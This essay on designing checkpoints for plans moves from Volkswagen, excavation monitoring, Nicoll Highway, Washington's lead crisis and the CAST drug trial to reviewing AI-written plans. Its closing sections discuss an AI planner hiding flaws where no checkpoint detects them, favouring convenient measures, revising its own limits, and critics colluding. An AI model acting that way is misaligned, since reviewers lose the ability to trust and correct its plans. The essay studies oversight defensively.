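A check applies only to the version checked. Volkswagen changed the software in cars already on the road, so a regulator who tested one of them in 2012 would have learned little about the same car after its update. The checker therefore needs a way to detect later changes, or has to test again.

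Failing must also have consequences for the designer. If the designer can resubmit the same bad design and face a new random draw each time, the design has an 88 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A checker can prevent this by recording each failure and requiring the designer to correct it before trying again.

Secret tests can be unfair to honest designers, who need to know what standard they have to meet. EPA published the limit and the general conditions but kept the particular tests to itself. Road results also vary with hills, traffic and temperature. The BMW met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road, so one high reading is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating. Investigations are expensive. In its letter about the 3.0-litre cars, California's regulator told Volkswagen that the continuing tests required "substantial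 resources". It offered to consider, in any later enforcement action, information from the company that reduced the resources needed.

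## Construction plans that state what will be measured

Regulators could test Volkswagen's cars because the cars already existed. An engineer planning a deep excavation has nothing finished to test, and the ground, which matters most, is largely unknown because a few boreholes sample only a tiny fraction of it. Conventional design assumes fairly poor ground and makes the walls and supports strong enough for it. This wastes steel and concrete where the ground is good, and the excavation can still fail where the ground is worse than assumed.

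In the observational method, engineers test their design during excavation. They write a plan that lists what they will measure as the work proceeds, the values they expect, and what the crew will do if the measurements differ. The measurements serve as test points built into the plan. Ralph Peck, an American engineer, set out the method in his 1969 lecture *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*.

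### Peck's steps on one excavation

Peck listed eight steps, which *The Observational Method*, by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, still recommends as a checklist. The example used here to illustrate them is a 12-metre-deep pit beside an old building, and all its numbers are invented. Concrete walls hold back the soil, and steel props across the pit hold the walls apart.

The engineers first explore the ground enough to learn its general nature and pattern, but not every detail. The boreholes show stiff clay, except for one that passes through a softer layer.

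They then assess the most probable conditions, in which the soft layer is a small pocket, and the worst they can conceive of, in which it runs the whole length of the wall.

Peck next bases the design on the most probable conditions. Two levels of props are enough for a small pocket, but the pit would need three for a continuous soft layer.

The engineers now choose what to observe. They pick the sideways movement of the wall, which they can measure with an inclinometer, a probe that records the tilt of a tube in the wall at each depth. They calculate the movement they expect with two levels of props, under the probable conditions and then under the worst:

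| Depth of pit | Probable conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4 mm | 6 mm |
| 6 m | 9 mm | 16 mm |
| 9 m | 14 mm | 30 mm |
| 12 m | 20 mm | 50 mm |

The old building will crack if the wall moves more than 40 millimetres, so the worst conditions would require the third level of props. Peck's sixth step, which he called the essential ingredient of the method, is to prepare such a response in advance for every foreseeable deviation. The plan must therefore state how far the wall may move before the crew installs the third level.

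The crew needs five days in all: one to take and check a reading, one to decide and three to install the props. Digging three metres takes ten days, so in the worst conditions the wall moves up to 2 millimetres a day, and it may keep moving after the digging stops. In those five days it could move another 10 millimetres. The inclinometer may also be wrong by 2 millimetres. The action level, at which the crew must respond, is therefore 40 − 10 − 2 = 28 millimetres.

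The warning level should be high enough that a sound wall doesn't reach it. The engineers expect 20 millimetres of movement at full depth, add 2 for instrument error and 2 as a margin, and set the warning level at 24.

| Wall movement | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| Below 24 mm | Keep digging and read the inclinometer daily |
| 24 to 28 mm | Read it twice a day, check the instrument, move the spare props to the edge of the pit |
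| 28 mm or more | Stop digging and install the third level of props |

The last two steps are to measure as the work proceeds and to change the design to suit the conditions that the measurements reveal.

If the spare props are in a depot and take another five days to arrive, the wall could move 20 millimetres before they are in place. The action level would have to drop to 18 millimetres, which even a structurally sound wall would exceed before the pit reached full depth. So the plan works only if someone pays to keep spare props on site, even though the crew may never use them.

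Two fixed levels also leave out information that the engineers already have. A reading of 15 millimetres at a depth of 6 metres is well below the warning level, but it is much closer to the worst-case prediction for that depth than to the probable one. Comparing each reading with both predictions would show the problem about six days before the wall reached 24 millimetres.

Instrument readings also need an accompanying record of the construction work, because a jump in movement has a different meaning if the crew removed a metre of soil that morning than if nobody was digging. O'Brien and colleagues find that this record can be harder to maintain than the instruments. They advise installing some instruments well before construction starts, so engineers can learn how much the readings vary with the weather and the seasons.

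### Starting with the cautious design

Engineers still argue about Peck's advice to design for the most probable conditions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a geotechnical specialist, a structural engineer and the owner of the building next door will rarely agree on what those conditions are. They also cite Muir-Wood's observation in 2000 that starting from the most probable conditions usually costs more in the end than starting from a cautious estimate. They recommend starting cautiously and making changes step by step as the measurements come in.

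For the invented pit, this means planning three levels of props from the outset. When the pit is 6 metres deep, the engineers check how far the wall has moved. If it has moved about 9 millimetres, they omit the third level, and if it has moved 16, they keep it. The measurements are the same as in Peck's version, but if the engineers miss the meeting or cannot agree, the crew installs the third level and the project loses some money. In Peck's version, the crew would continue digging while the wall moved.

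The western ticket hall at Tottenham Court Road, a station on London's Crossrail line, followed the cautious pattern, although nobody had planned it that way. *Application of the Observational Method on Crossrail projects* (Chen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the contractors began with a conventional design that complied with the code. By the third stage of digging, the ground had moved less than predicted, so the engineers introduced the observational method and left out the lowest level of props. This saved time and money. Time was especially important because the floor slab had to be in place before two tunnel boring machines arrived, according to *Application of observational method at Crossrail Tottenham Court Road station, UK* (Yeow, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014).

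Engineers can estimate in advance whether the observational method is likely to save money. Suppose that the third level of props in the invented pit costs £200,000, and that the extra design work and monitoring for the method cost £40,000. If the crew has to add the props in a hurry, the props and the delay cost £300,000. With a 20 percent chance of needing them, the expected cost of the method is £40,000 + 0.2 × £300,000 = £100,000, half the price of installing them regardless. The method no longer saves money when that chance exceeds about 53 percent. Schweckendiek and Korff, in *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*, describe this kind of calculation and suggest updating the probabilities as readings arrive. They also describe setting the action level at the reading where the chance of failure reaches the highest that the engineers will accept.

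### The rules in Eurocode 7

Eurocode 7 is the European standard for designing foundations, excavations and other structures in the ground. Its 2004 edition was the first code of practice to explicitly permit the observational method. Before construction began, engineers using the method had to set acceptable limits of behaviour, assess the range of possible behaviour, and show that the actual behaviour would probably stay within the limits. They also needed a monitoring plan, instruments and procedures fast enough to keep up with possible ground movement, and a contingency plan.

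The 2024 edition, which will fully replace the old one by 2028, gives the method the same standing as the usual calculation with safety factors. Its Clause 4.7 is stricter about what engineers must prepare. They must draw up a range of complete designs, called design variants, that together cover every foreseeable response of the ground. They must check each variant against collapse and excessive movement, and write construction specifications for it. The contingency plan must include ways to prevent immediate failure and instructions for choosing another variant when a reading passes its threshold.

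The invented pit has two variants, one with two levels of props and one with three. If the wall moves more than 28 millimetres, the crew switches to a design that engineers have already checked, so nobody has to design anything while the wall is moving. Each extra variant takes design work, though, and Schweckendiek and Korff warn that this extra work can soon cancel the benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues do not think the Eurocode clauses improve on Peck. They criticize the 2004 edition for leaving out communication between designers and builders and for giving too little weight to records of the actual construction work. The new edition partly addresses the complaint about records by requiring engineers who use the method to document the conditions they encountered and justify the measures they took.

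### Where the method cannot work

Peck ruled out the method wherever nobody can change the design during construction. The obstacle may be physical, a contract that fixes every detail, or an approval process too slow for the ground conditions. Clause 4.7 also bans the method where monitoring "does not allow detection of incipient failures", since an action level is not useful if the structure gives no measurable sign before it breaks.

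O'Brien and colleagues describe three British projects that ran into these limits. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, engineers had to dig above existing tunnels whose concrete lining was not bolted together. Removing soil could relieve the pressure that held the lining in place and cause a tunnel to collapse suddenly. To use the observational method there, the engineers would have had to measure the total stress around the lining ring, which they couldn't do reliably. Instead, they removed the danger with local works and used the observational method for most of the basement excavation.

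At Limehouse Basin in London, the designers based the design of a temporary steel wall on the most probable ground properties. A trial with a weakened prop indicated that the wall might fail within seven days, which would have been too little warning for a remedy.

The third case is more troubling because nobody foresaw it, and Peck's sixth step covers only deviations that someone has thought of. Tunnelling for the Heathrow Express railway moved the ground under three multi-storey car parks. One cracked badly after moving only 5 to 10 millimetres, while two that looked much the same moved further without significant damage. The damaged car park's stiff columns were cast in one piece with its foundations and first floor, so it could not give way a little as the others did. A movement limit based on the other two car parks would have been reached too late to prevent the damage.

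### Nicoll Highway

At about 3.30 pm on 20 April 2004, some 110 metres of a subway excavation in Singapore caved in, and part of Nicoll Highway collapsed with it. Four people died. According to the Committee of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), the interim report of the official investigation, the pit was about 30 metres deep at the time and was meant to reach 33, the deepest excavation in marine clay in Singapore. The Land Transport Authority owned the project. A joint venture of the construction firms Nishimatsu and Lum Chang had designed the temporary walls and supports and was building them.

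Steel struts crossed the pit to hold the walls apart, and beams called walers ran along the walls to spread the force of each strut. The government's summary of the final report, *Committee of Inquiry concludes string of critical design errors caused collapse* (2005), traces the disaster to two design mistakes. The builder used a soil model that overestimated the strength of the clay, so the walls had to resist more force than they were designed for. The connections between struts and walers were also too weak, and departures from the design during construction weakened them further, which left the support system about 50 percent weaker than it should have been. When the connections at the ninth level failed, the rest of the system could not take over their load.

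The project had the main elements of the observational method: instruments, predictions and preset review levels. The inclinometers showed the walls moving far more than predicted, and the readings repeatedly passed the review levels. But the monitoring staff did not read the inclinometers at key places every day during critical periods. MIT News (2008) reports that the loads measured by gauges on the struts were smaller than expected, and that the engineers were apparently unaware that a catastrophic failure was possible. As with Hubble's mirror, two kinds of instrument disagreed and the staff trusted the wrong one. The builder and the Land Transport Authority relied heavily on the strut readings, which the Committee of Inquiry later found to be wrong.

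When the wall movements passed the review levels, the builder carried out back analyses. In a back analysis, engineers adjust the assumed soil properties until their model reproduces the measured movement, then use the adjusted model to predict what will happen next. The technique is legitimate, and O'Brien and colleagues use it to decide whether a design can safely change, but it is easy to abuse.

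Suppose the wall of the invented pit has moved 16 millimetres at a depth of 6 metres. One set of soil properties fits this measurement and predicts 50 millimetres at full depth, so the crew must install the third level of props. Another set, with a different mix of stiffness and water pressure, fits equally well but predicts only 35 millimetres at full depth. An engineer who wants to keep digging can choose the second set and raise the action level from 28 to 36 millimetres. But the building next door still cracks at 40 millimetres, and the instrument still has an error of 2 millimetres. The props still take five days to install, and the new action level leaves only one. A measurement can justify a new prediction, but it justifies a new limit only if it changes something the limit was based on, such as the strength of the building or the speed of the response.

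The Committee found that both critical back analyses for the stretch that collapsed were flawed, and that all the experts agreed the second one should have stopped the work there. It warned that a back analysis can turn into "a curve fitting exercise for the purpose of justifying the continuation of work". Under the 2024 edition of Eurocode 7, a crew that reaches a threshold has to switch to another variant that engineers have already checked, instead of just recalculating the current one.

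### Why the digging continued

Large wall movements had become familiar. According to World Construction Network, walls elsewhere on the same contract had moved by 200 to 400 millimetres, and crews had finished the work without a collapse. *Lessons learned from the collapse of the Nicoll Highway in Singapore* notes that builders there had used this type of construction for more than 30 years with few accidents, and blames a culture of complacency. The Committee found that the builder responded to each new problem with the same standard repairs, whether or not they suited the location. It also criticized the balance between production pressures and safety, and found that nobody issued a stop-work order before the collapse.

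World Construction Network is more forgiving of the monitoring. It argues that the wall movement alone would not have brought down the excavation, and that the instruments gave no early warning of the connection failure because the strut loads looked safe. The Committee, however, wrote that there had been warnings from an early stage. Both can be right, because the inclinometers could not show which part would break but did show that the ground was behaving differently from the design. The Committee's interim report recommended a proper review of the design and its assumptions whenever any part of the works exceeds its design level. Since the weak connections were partly a design error, a competent review could have found them without instruments.

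On the last day, the struts made loud "thung" noises for six hours, which was far too short a time to strengthen the supports but long enough to get people out. After the collapse, government inspectors found that the Authority's other deep excavations had evacuation plans and drills, but no clear guidelines on what should trigger an immediate evacuation. An agreed response to a warning therefore needs at least two parts, one for saving the structure and one for getting people out when it is too late to save it.

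### Who may stop work or change a limit

The builder at Nicoll Highway had designed the supports, was building them, and hired the firms that read the instruments. It also carried out the back analyses, so it was judging its own excavation while bearing the cost of any delay. An AI planner that can revise its own limits might have a similar conflict of interest.

The Land Transport Authority should have been a check on the builder, but it was the developer, the construction supervisor and the building control unit all at once. The same person was the Authority's project director and the "qualified person" with the legal duty to supervise the work. The interim report found that these relationships left a gap in decision-making and caused uncertainty on the site. The Committee's final report held the Authority's whole project team responsible for the failure to stop work, and its most senior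 officer primarily accountable.

The Committee wanted both owner and contractor to be responsible for stopping work when readings exceeded preset levels, with senior managers experienced enough to make that decision. It advised the Authority to consider appointing a qualified person from outside the organization, and wanted workers to be able to report unsafe practices. The Authority began requiring site staff to report any reading above a trigger value immediately to a committee of senior and project staff. It also began hiring instrumentation firms itself instead of leaving this to its contractors.

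Clause 4.7 of the Eurocode doesn't specify who may raise a limit. Stopping work and raising a limit need different rules because the consequences of a mistake differ. An unnecessary stop would delay the hypothetical pit by a few days, while an unjustified increase in the action level could bring down the building next door. It makes sense to let any supervisor who sees a reading of 28 millimetres stop the digging alone, but to require the agreement of an independent engineer, who gains nothing from finishing early, before anyone raises that figure. The levels also need enough margin to prevent frequent false alarms, or supervisors will hesitate to stop work.

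Independent approval takes time, and in the invented pit each extra day of waiting lowers the action level by 2 millimetres. O'Brien and colleagues describe a way to do most of the checking early. The team chooses a few construction stages as "verification points" and holds a workshop with the independent checker at each one. If analysis of the readings indicates the later stages will stay within the preset limits, the checker can approve changes the team has already planned, such as leaving out a level of props.

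Singapore's current framework for using the observational method in deep excavations moves even more of the work to the start. Designers must prepare both a cautious and a most probable scenario, and have both independently checked and officially approved before digging begins. The crew then follows one or the other, depending on the readings at each decision point. According to O'Brien and colleagues, contractors often dislike the arrangement because most of them work for a fixed price and have to pay for the extra design, site investigation and monitoring themselves. They recover none of that money if the readings point to the cautious scenario.

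## What test points in an AI-generated plan would be

Engineers can build measurements into an excavation plan because the plan is written down before anyone digs. An AI system need not produce such a document. In an essay, Eric Drexler contrasts two ways of organizing very capable AI. In one, a single agent with its own goals plans internally, perhaps in a form nobody can read, and then acts. In the other, which Drexler calls the open agency model, people state a goal and several AI models each propose a plan. Other models criticize and compare the proposals, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget. Monitoring systems report the results, which guide changes to the plan.

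Drexler notes that one powerful model could in principle fill any or all of these roles. The handover between roles helps a reviewer because, if one system writes the plan and another carries it out, the plan has to exist outside both. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, people choose among plans with advice from competing AI systems.

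A plan can be easy to read and still give a reviewer nothing to check. For example, a reviewer can understand the instruction "Replace chlorine with chloramine in November and monitor water quality" but cannot tell from it whether the change will work or, once it has begun, whether it is working.

### From circuits to water pipes

Washington, D.C., made that change in late 2000. Chlorine reacts with natural material in water to form by-products that may harm health, and chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, forms fewer of them. The highest quarterly average for one regulated group of by-products fell from 84 parts per billion (ppb) in 1999 to 46 in 2006, according to EPA's 2007 fact sheet *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*.

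But many older homes in the city received their water through lead pipes. High doses of chlorine in the 1990s had coated the insides of those pipes with a lead scale that barely dissolves. Chloramine changed the water's chemistry, which changed the scale, and lead began to enter the water. EPA attributes the lead to a combination of the earlier high chlorine doses, low and varying pH, and the switch to chloramine. A federal rule requires action when more than a tenth of sampled homes exceed 15 ppb of lead, and Washington repeatedly exceeded that limit until the end of 2004.

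Trying a single step of a plan like this by itself, on a small scale, is the equivalent of setting a chip's state through a scan chain. Washington did this with its remedy, orthophosphate, which forms a protective coating inside pipes. The city's water utility added it to part of the network on 1 June 2004. After the trial gave good results, the treatment plants extended it to the whole city on 23 August. EPA now advises utilities to study corrosion before they introduce chloramine.

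Measuring an intermediate result in a plan corresponds to reading a chip's inner state. If one district's water supply changes over first, the lead in its tap water gives information about the scale in its buried pipes, which nobody can inspect directly. Without that measurement, the reviewer has to trust the plan's assumption about the scale.

The fault model becomes a list of ways the plan could fail. WHO's *Water safety plan manual* (2023) recommends writing each entry in the form "X happens because of Y". "Dirty pipes" is a poor entry because the cause could be broken pipes, abnormal flow or neglected maintenance, and each needs a different remedy. A good entry for Washington would have been "lead rises at the tap because the new disinfectant dissolves the scale in lead pipes". To find entries, WHO suggests asking what has gone wrong in the past, what is wrong now and what could go wrong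 later, and then inspecting the whole system on foot. A planner that works only from documents would miss problems like the one found on such a visit in Liberia, where rain had washed the soil off a town's main supply pipe and left it exposed beside a busy road.

Even a careful list of possible causes might have missed the problem in Washington, because the federal rule on lead rested on the conventional assumption that pipes contain a different kind of scale from the one found there. But measuring lead at the tap detects contamination whatever its cause, just as tests for stuck wires also catch many defects they were not designed to find.

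### What a reviewable step contains

WHO's template for monitoring a water supply has entries for what to measure, where, when, how and by whom, plus a critical limit and a corrective action. It is for a system that is already running. A plan that changes something also needs to state the assumption behind each step, the result the planner predicts, and a way to undo the change.

Suppose an AI planner proposes the same switch for another city with lead pipes, where by-products now stand at 80 ppb. The planner divides the work into laboratory tests on old pipes dug out of the ground, a trial in one district, and then the rest of the city. The entry for the district trial might look like this, with invented numbers:

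| Entry | Chloramine in one district for six months |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The scale in the lead pipes will not dissolve |
| Predicted range | By-products fall to 40–55 ppb within a month, and nine homes in ten stay below a lead level that is itself between 4 and 9 ppb |
| Who measures | The state regulator's laboratory, in homes that it selects |
| Deadline | Lead results every week, and a final report before the city orders equipment for the other districts |
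| Limit | 12 ppb of lead on the same measure |
| Response | Return the district to chlorine, then test orthophosphate there |
| Way back | The chlorine equipment stays connected and staffed for a year |

The limit depends on how long the response takes, as in Peck's method for excavations. If the laboratory needs two weeks for each result, the changeover takes another week, and lead could rise by 1 ppb a week, the limit has to be 12 ppb, which is 3 ppb below the federal level of 15.

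A reading of 11 ppb is below the limit, so nobody has to stop the trial. But it is outside the predicted range, which means the planner misunderstood the pipes, and the reviewer should want an explanation before the city extends the change.

A planner could make its predictions so vague that they would almost never be wrong, for example by giving a range of 0 to 20 ppb. A reviewer can catch this before work begins by checking whether each listed failure would push at least one reading outside its predicted range. If a failure would leave every reading in range, the plan has no test for it. A reading that would stay in range under every failure is useless as a checkpoint.

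A plan can have a warning level as well as a limit, as in an excavation. WHO describes an Australian utility, Coliban Water, that keeps its water between pH 6.0 and 6.5 at one treatment stage. Operators intervene if the pH stays below 5.8 or above 6.8 for 15 minutes, and the plant shuts down automatically if it stays below 5.5 or above 7.0 for 45 minutes. The waiting times prevent a brief disturbance from triggering either response.

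Washington was already measuring lead in its water, but the readings did not prompt quick action. EPA dates the first excessive results to the monitoring period from July 2000 to June 2001, while *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results*, from the city's utility, DC Water, dates them to June 2002. NRDC's *Lead Coalition Report*, from a campaign group, complained that the utility and the operator of the treatment plants had clear warnings in 2000 and 2001 and did not act on them promptly. The utility, then called WASA, did not announce until May 2004 that chloramine appeared to be the cause (WASA 2004). If the plan for the switch had listed intact lead scale as an assumption and lead levels in tap water as its test, the first bad reading would have pointed to the switch.

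The fallback needs as much scrutiny as the limit. Returning to chlorine would have raised the by-products again, and the original scale had taken years of high doses to form. A fallback can therefore get worse during a trial, so the plan should specify how long it will remain usable.

### What the checkpoints are worth

Suppose that one AI-written plan in five has a serious flaw. Each plan has four checkpoints, and each checkpoint independently has a 50 percent chance of exposing the flaw. A flawed plan therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four. Of 1,000 plans, all 800 sound ones pass, along with an average of 12.5 of the 200 flawed ones, so about 1.5 percent of the plans that pass are flawed.

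Now suppose 30 percent of flaws can't be detected by any checkpoint, just as a plan that measured only by-products would have missed the lead problem. Then 60 of the 200 flawed plans pass however many checkpoints there are. Of the other 140, 8.75 pass, so the share of passing plans that are flawed rises to 7.9 percent.

| Checkpoints | Flawed plans among those that pass, all flaws visible | The same, 30% of flaws invisible |
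|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 7.0% |

More checkpoints of the same kind cannot bring the last column below 7 percent, because the 60 invisible flaws among 860 passed plans already account for that much. If the reviewer instead adds a new kind of measurement that cuts the invisible share from 30 to 10 percent, four checkpoints bring the column down to 3.8 percent, a better result than eight checkpoints of the old kind would give.

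False alarms set another limit. If each checkpoint also stops one sound plan in 20, four checkpoints together stop about 148 of the 800 sound plans, and about half of the stopped plans are sound. Reviewers will probably start to ignore the alarms if half of them are false.

These numbers are invented, and the share of flaws that are invisible in real AI-written plans is largely unknown. The case for checkpoints depends on keeping that share small, which requires five things. A reviewer must be able to judge the steps separately, and someone other than the planner must be able to judge the predictions. Results must arrive before any step that can't be undone, the measurements must track the goal, and the planner must not hide flaws.

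### Judging one step at a time

Supporters find their best evidence in software. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent runs it. Each tool the agent can use has a contract, like the ones programmers write for functions. A refund tool, for example, might require that the order exists and that the refund is no larger than the price. The checker uses Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to show that each use of a tool meets its conditions and that no path through the plan ends in a violation of the operator's policies. If a plan contains a smaller plan, the checker ignores the steps inside it and relies on its contract.

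This works because the operator can write down everything about a refund that matters to the next step. Nobody could have done that for the new disinfectant, because its effect on the pipes depended on chlorine doses from years before and on acidity that varied with the season. The step "change the disinfectant" affected the step "deliver the water" through a part of the system that the plan did not mention. Ariane 5 failed in a similar way, because the description of an interface left out a condition.

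Dependencies also cause trouble in text-only plans. According to *GNNVerifier* (2026), existing checkers for AI-written plans often overlook how the steps depend on one another. It represents the plan as a graph and scores each step, each link between steps and the plan as a whole. A commenter on Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* goes further, arguing that even if every part of the kind of organization Drexler describes behaves well, the whole can drift somewhere nobody wants, as happens with harmful companies made up of good people.

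Separate checks are therefore strongest for plans made of software calls and weakest for plans that involve physical or social systems with a long history. A reviewer can partly make up for this weakness by requiring a small trial of all the steps together, such as the district trial, which does not depend on a correct description of the pipes.

### The missing golden unit

A plan has no known-good unit or trusted simulation to supply the expected results. If a plan would switch a city's water to chloramine, for example, no one can measure the converted system because it does not exist yet. The most convenient source of expected values is the planner whose work is under review.

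In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Xu, Mitra and colleagues had a planner, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, divide each task into steps and write a pass test for every step, either as a short program or as an instruction to another AI model. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, carried out the steps. If a result failed its test, the model tried again, up to three times by default, and if it still failed, the planner wrote a new plan.

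For example, one olympiad problem was to decide whether some value of *x* never satisfies an equation, whatever the value of *a*. The weaker model rearranged the equation to get *a* as a fraction, found that the denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, and gave both as answers. But −2 also makes the numerator zero, and it satisfies the original equation for every *a*. A general-purpose checker that was given only the previous step accepted the answer. The planner's own test used the original equation and rejected −2, and the model then corrected its answer.

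Across 500 olympiad problems, accuracy was 32.0 percent when the planner had only one attempt and 41.2 percent when failed tests could trigger a new plan. GPT-4.1 working alone scored 40.8 percent, so the gain over simply using the stronger model was tiny. The tests were also poor evidence that an answer was right:

| Task set | Right | Wrong but passed the tests | Right but failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
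| Olympiad mathematics | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Questions that combine several news articles | 78.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| Basic programming | 93.9% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| Hard programming | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |

On the olympiad problems, 58.8 percent of the answers were wrong, and the planner's tests caught only about one in 17 of them, so about 58 percent of the answers that passed were wrong. On hard programming problems, where a test can run the code, the tests caught about 60 percent of the wrong answers but also rejected more than half of the right ones. Retrying probably makes the olympiad figure worse, because a model that retries until a test passes ends up with the wrong answers that the test cannot detect.

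Both models are old, and a stronger planner would write better tests. But its plans would also have subtler flaws, which its tests might still miss. The experiment suggests that tests written by the planner are useful for repairing a plan but much less useful for approving one.

A reviewer has other sources of expected values. If a plan must obey explicit rules, the reviewer can check it mathematically. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists model checking, which explores every state that a plan can reach, along with structural checks and formal proofs. These methods all compare a plan with a written specification, so they can show that it never spends more than its budget, but not that lead will stay below 9 ppb.

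For forecasts about the world, the reviewer can ask a second planner to predict the same quantity without seeing the first planner's answer. If one predicts 4 to 9 ppb and the other 10 to 25, the reviewer knows which assumption to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models that learned from the same textbooks would probably both have assumed the wrong kind of scale.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes something closer to a chip simulation. AI systems would build formal models of the relevant part of the world, and people would review the models much as programmers review code. Such a model could produce expected values for many plans, and people could inspect it for errors, but a single mistake in it could affect all of those plans.

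If the city changes one district, the easiest reference to obtain may be a similar district left alone, which shows what would have happened anyway. In Washington, WASA's 2004 announcement rested on samples of customers' water from April and early May, when the treatment plants had temporarily gone back to chlorine. That year, EPA warned against drawing firm conclusions from a limited set of test data. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the chlorine from anything else that changed that spring, but a comparison with a neighbouring district kept on chloramine could have done so.

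### Results that arrive too late

A checkpoint is useful only if its result arrives while someone can still act on it. If two of the four checkpoints in the earlier calculation return results after the last reversible step, only the other two count. Assuming every flaw is visible, the share of passing plans that are flawed then rises from 1.5 percent to 5.9 percent.

Drexler expects good plans to deal with this as human projects do. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes work divided into bounded tasks whose results inform later decisions, and argues that changing course is no special problem when plans include steps for revising them. Many ordinary projects support this view. For example, a company can release software to 1 percent of its users first, and a city can change its water supply one district at a time.

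The commenter on Drexler's earlier essay is less confident that organizations will use the feedback. Companies, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Washington took at least two years from its first excessive lead readings to a citywide remedy, even though nothing technical prevented an earlier trial of orthophosphate. An agreed response and a named person with the authority to carry it out help guard against this kind of delay.

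Other plans, such as publishing a state secret or merging two companies, have no reversible stage to test. All the checking has to come before such steps, so the reviewer again has to judge forecasts rather than results.

Early readings can also look bad when a plan is working. *Getting It Right* describes a trial that tested whether tight control of blood sugar would protect the eyesight of 1,441 people with diabetes. The researchers tracked microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are associated with loss of vision. These increased early on, and a strict limit on them could have ended the trial. Over a longer period, the treatment clearly reduced visual impairment. If the planner expects a measure to get worse before it gets better, the planner has to include that decline in the predicted range in advance. An explanation that appears only after the bad reading deserves the same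 suspicion as the back analyses at Nicoll Highway.

### The measure that improved while patients died

Heart attacks often leave people with extra heartbeats, and patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed several drugs to suppress the extra beats without verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden deaths. They reasoned that removing the warning sign would also remove the danger.

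The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients needed to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and to have at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main comparison, so everyone in it had already passed the intermediate test.

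Researchers then gave 755 of these patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave the other 743 a placebo. Over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 on the placebo (3.5 percent) died, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Non-fatal complications were equally common in both groups, so a reviewer watching for those would have seen no warning either.

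The mechanism was unknown at the time. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) reports one suggestion that the drugs slow the electrical signal as it crosses the heart, which makes it easier for the signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The extra beats predicted death well in untreated patients, but no longer did when a drug changed them by a route that also affected something else.

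Heart medicine also has measures that reliably predict outcomes. In *Surrogate endpoints*, Ellenberg (1993) gives the example of high blood pressure. Patients feel no immediate benefit from lowering it, but many trials have shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood pressure drug only has to be shown to lower blood pressure. Blood pressure differs from the measure used in CAST because earlier trials had followed both it and the outcome. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against reading too much into CAST, which enrolled a narrow, high-risk group. Doctors later extended its result to heart conditions it had not studied.

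In the *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium*, the cardiologist Udelson suggests a middle position. When a treatment changes a measure, doctors should treat the change as a "probability signal" about the outcome, not as a substitute for it. Reviewers of plans could do the same. The city has to rely on readings of by-products in the water because the cancers they stand in for would take decades to appear. But it can check whether other cities' experience supports the link between by-products and cancer, and give the readings less weight if it does not.

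The plan should also include at least one measurement of harm that the planner was not trying to improve. That measurement was lead in Washington and deaths in CAST, where comparison with the placebo group showed the difference within months. Such a measurement is more important when an AI planner searches thousands of possible plans for the one with the best predicted readings, because the search will also find plans that improve the readings without improving anything else.

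### When the planner hides the flaw

The earlier calculation assumes that flaws are accidental and occur without regard to where the checkpoints are. A planner that hides flaws can put them where no checkpoint will detect them. If this raises the share of undetectable flaws from 30 to 90 percent, four checkpoints leave 18.5 percent of passed plans flawed, only slightly better than the 20 percent without any review. Reviewers can respond as regulators did after the Volkswagen case, by choosing some of the measurements themselves after the plan is fixed.

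Hiding does not require a lie. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents the researcher Holman's reading of the heart-drug story as a case of massive sponsorship bias in which the drug industry's financial interests were central. Someone with a stake in the result can promote a convenient measure and sincerely believe in it. A planner that learned to get its plans approved might likewise favour measures that look good, with no representation of deceit for an inspector to find.

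Drexler proposes setting AI systems against each other. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that the objection that they would collude assumes conditions designers can avoid. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that communicate freely and meet repeatedly. It becomes fragile when there are many actors with different training and opposed tasks, when they can exchange little information, when each decision stands alone, and when a single defector can ruin it. A critic whose only task is to find flaws in a plan doesn't need general goodwill towards people to report them.

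Making the critics different enough from one another may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Suppose three critics each miss a planted flaw 30 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model, or learned from nearly the same data, they may miss the same flaws, which would keep the figure close to 30 percent even without collusion. Drexler's roles do not by themselves guarantee independence, since one model could fill several of them. A reviewer would have to measure independence, for example by planting known flaws in plans and recording which critics miss which ones.

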